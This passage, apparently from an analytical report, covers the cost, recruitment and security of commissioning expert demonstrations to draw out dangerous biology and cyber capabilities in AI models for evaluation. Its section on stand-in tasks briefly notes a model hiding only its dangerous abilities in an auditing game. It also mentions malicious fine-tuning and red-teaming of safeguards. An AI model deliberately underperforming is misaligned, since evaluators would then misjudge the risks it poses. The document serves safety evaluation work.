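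Opinions differ on how scarce experts are. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says AI developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS. Foody has an interest in making his company's experts sound scarce. Barber and Denain's article for the research group Epoch AI drew on 18 people who build or buy RL training tasks. One company founder told them that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is.

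Both may be right about different kinds of work. Mercor has more than 30,000 contractors active in a typical week, according to Sacra, and OpenAI found hundreds of biologists for one general test. Many biologists can explain a failed PCR, but far fewer can write from experience about a difficult virus procedure, and some of those can't or won't take the job.

### Who can take the work

Citizenship is the most visible restriction. Mercor's advert for people to write biology problems was open only to US citizens living in the United States. Applicants for the protocol study had to be citizens of a country in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Canada, the UK, Australia or New Zealand). The *Virologist* advert specified a "U.S. person" living in one of those five countries. Many of Mercor's adverts also exclude people in two common US visa categories, H-1B (for skilled foreign workers)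 and STEM OPT (for recent science graduates). Younger scientists do much of the hands-on work in American laboratories, and many of them are on temporary visas.

"U.S. person" is a term from American export-control law that covers citizens, permanent residents and some refugees. Mercor doesn't say why it uses the term. The reason could be the law or a customer's security policy. The law is a problem for anyone commissioning dangerous demonstrations because it covers technical information as well as goods. Giving a foreign citizen controlled information about producing a listed pathogen can count as an export, even if both people work in the same American building. The rules mostly exempt published information, but evaluators want unpublished detail.

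Secrecy law excludes some of the people who know most about dangerous capabilities. A former scientist on a classified biodefence programme, or a former hacker for an intelligence agency, usually has a lifelong duty not to disclose what they learned there. They may need official permission to write on the subject at all, and getting it could take longer than 14 business days.

Employers also limit what experts can contribute. Contracts often restrict outside work or give the employer rights over what staff produce, and penetration testers usually promise to keep clients' weaknesses confidential. Mercor says in its adverts that its projects won't involve confidential or proprietary information. Scientists often develop unpublished protocols, like those OpenAI wanted for TroubleshootingBench, in an employer's laboratory, and the employer may consider them its property. That leaves unpublished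 practical knowledge that nobody else owns, which can be hard to identify.

Some experts will refuse the work for ethical reasons. A complete, reviewed solution to a dangerous task is itself hazardous, and its author can't control who reads it later. Recruiters seem aware of this. Handshake offers $65 to $158 for testing models' safeguards on weapons topics in *AI Red Teamer, CBRNE*, and assures applicants that "the goal is not to generate harmful content". An evaluator commissioning hazardous demonstrations couldn't give that assurance. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many experts decline such work. Reluctance is probably weaker in computer security, where researchers routinely publish details of flaws once a fix is available.

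Each restriction shrinks the pool left by the others. Suppose, for example, that 200 virologists have carried out a certain procedure. If a third meet the citizenship rule, half of those have an employer who allows the work, half of the remainder are willing, and half of these are free in a given month, about eight are left. Higher pay would make more virologists willing and available, but it wouldn't change anyone's citizenship or release them from a duty of secrecy.

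### Keeping the material safe

Recruiting through an outside company also creates a security risk, because a breach there could expose its customers' data. In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect to AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor was among the thousands of companies affected. A hacking group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, and there were unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed some customers' datasets.

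*Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta stopped its work with Mercor after a data breach, while OpenAI investigated but carried on. According to court filings and the hackers' claims, the stolen material included about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Such a theft puts contractors on an ordinary project at risk of fraud. If the project were on biological weapons, it would let a hostile group identify scientists with the knowledge it wanted.

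The people hired can be a risk too. Sacra cites a Forbes report that contractors suspected of being North Korean had got into Mercor's network of experts. ActiveFence, which recruits specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to test AI systems, requires a screening exam and a background check. Such checks are sensible, but they take too long for a two-week project.

The safest arrangement would be to have experts write on the evaluator's offline machines in a guarded building. This would exclude anyone who can't travel, and nearly all the adverts above are for remote work. The fine-tuned model needs the same protection as the demonstrations because it may have learned what they teach. Wallace and colleagues did not release the weights of their maliciously fine-tuned model.

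Security also prevents sellers from offering the same dangerous demonstrations to several customers, so one customer has to pay the full cost. People who sell RL tasks told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to a task cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights.

### The case for harmless tasks

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by commissioning demonstrations of harmless tasks that need similar skills. A virologist might write about growing a harmless virus in cell culture, and a chemist about making an ordinary drug ingredient. Most scientists could legally write these demonstrations from home, and a leak would matter much less. Outside researchers could also check them, which they can't do with secret ones.

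People can carry out harmless procedures, too. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure with or without an AI system. An evaluator could similarly have technicians follow a commissioned protocol and add the real result to the demonstration.

Harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks are already normal in testing. Wallace and colleagues describe most of OpenAI's biology tests as harmless proxies, and the released model refused often on only one of the four internal tests. A harmless test only has to be about as difficult as the dangerous task, but harmless training examples have to teach the model, or prompt it to use, something that it will then apply to the dangerous task.

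Harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks may fail in several ways. Some knowledge has no harmless counterpart, such as how a particular pathogen behaves in storage. A model may also hide only its dangerous abilities, as Oak did in the auditing game. Stand-ins can also be too easy. Epoch AI found that models rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, and demonstrating a task that a model already does perfectly can't reveal much.

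Splitting a dangerous procedure into ordinary steps keeps more of the realism. The company Active Site did this for a trial it describes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on molecular biology tasks, including a core set that together cover what someone would need to build a virus from scratch. Access to AI models from mid-2025 gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the whole core set, though the trend was positive. When used for training, demonstrations of separate steps leave out the work of joining them, such as recognising that a mediocre result in one experiment will ruin a later one.

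The evaluator has to weigh the loss of realism against the number of examples. At the same rates as before, all twelve experts would produce 15 accepted harmless demonstrations in 14 business days. If only three of them could work on the dangerous version, they would produce about four in that time. Four realistic examples might be better for unlocking an ability the model already has, but 15 varied harmless ones are probably more useful for teaching judgement about experiments, and the evaluator can get more of them later.

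A reasonable compromise is to train on harmless demonstrations and keep a small, well-guarded set of dangerous problems for testing. These problems need only questions and answers, so experts don't have to write as much hazardous text. If the model improves on both new harmless problems and the dangerous ones, the skill has carried over. If it improves only on the harmless ones, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or the training failed to draw it out. The evaluator might then pay for a few demonstrations of the real task.

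In computer security, stand-in tasks lose much less realism. Breaking into a practice network takes the same commands and many of the same techniques as breaking into a real one, although practice networks often have no defenders.

### Model-written solutions and reinforcement learning

Model-written traces are very cheap. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a typical record of an attempt at a demanding task is about 100,000 tokens long. Grok 4, a model now more than a year old, cost $15 per million output tokens, or $1.50 per attempt. Even if only one attempt in 50 succeeds, a successful trace costs $75, provided a program can recognise success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the Zero Energy network took about 15 hours and cost $168. A human expert paid $200 to $250 an hour would earn $3,000 or more in that time.

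The saving is smaller in biology because someone has to check each trace. Two three-hour reviews at $100 an hour cost $600, whether an expert or a model wrote the trace. If half the machine-written traces pass, each accepted one costs about $1,200, compared with $4,400 for one written by an expert. If reviewers miss more errors in fluent machine-written text than in a colleague's, some of that saving comes from accepting worse demonstrations.

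An expert could also correct a model's attempt instead of starting from scratch. If this takes four hours, it would cost $2,000, the same as a short biology problem. The result would stay closer to the model's own style, which helped in the mathematics experiments. But the expert might tidy up the model's plan when they should have rejected it.

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the cost of an RL task at $200 to $2,000, including the automatic grader but not the computing. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate from Mechanize of about $2,400 per task for computing, which brings the total to $2,600 to $4,400, about the same as a demonstration. Mechanize sells RL tasks and argues that buyers shouldn't economise on them. In its own article, it forecasts a cost of a few thousand dollars for the following year. The estimate is also for developers' main training runs, and an evaluator's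 shorter run could cost much less.

RL's main advantage for an evaluator in a hurry is that it needs less expert time. A developer can buy or reassign computing power within a day, but it can't get another virologist so quickly. One interviewee said SFT works better where good solutions are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. Much laboratory work is also hard to grade reliably, but good solutions to it are expensive to produce.

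RL also gets stuck on tasks that the model never solves. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. When a model always fails, the task may be too hard for it, or impossible because of a mistake in the question. One founder's remedy was to have another person solve the task without seeing the answer. A written record of that solution would show that the task is possible and could serve as a demonstration to get RL started.

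In security, there may soon be few such tasks left for people. The security company OtterSec complains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that organisers spend months on an original challenge, and then a model released the day before the contest solves it on the first try. Model-written solutions to new challenges are therefore plentiful, and competitors who use AI may publish writeups that are partly a model's work. An evaluator who wants human reasoning will increasingly have to pay for it and supervise the writing. One way to supervise it is to require video recordings of the work sessions, as Mercor did in its protocol study.

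Most of the adverts already ask experts to set problems, write rubrics or judge answers, tasks that are harder to hand over to the model under test than writing solutions. If a biology problem with a checked answer takes two hours, the twelve experts' 504 hours would produce about 250 of them instead of 31 long demonstrations. The evaluator could train the model on those problems with RL, see which ones it still fails after a hundred or so attempts, and pay for full solutions only to those.
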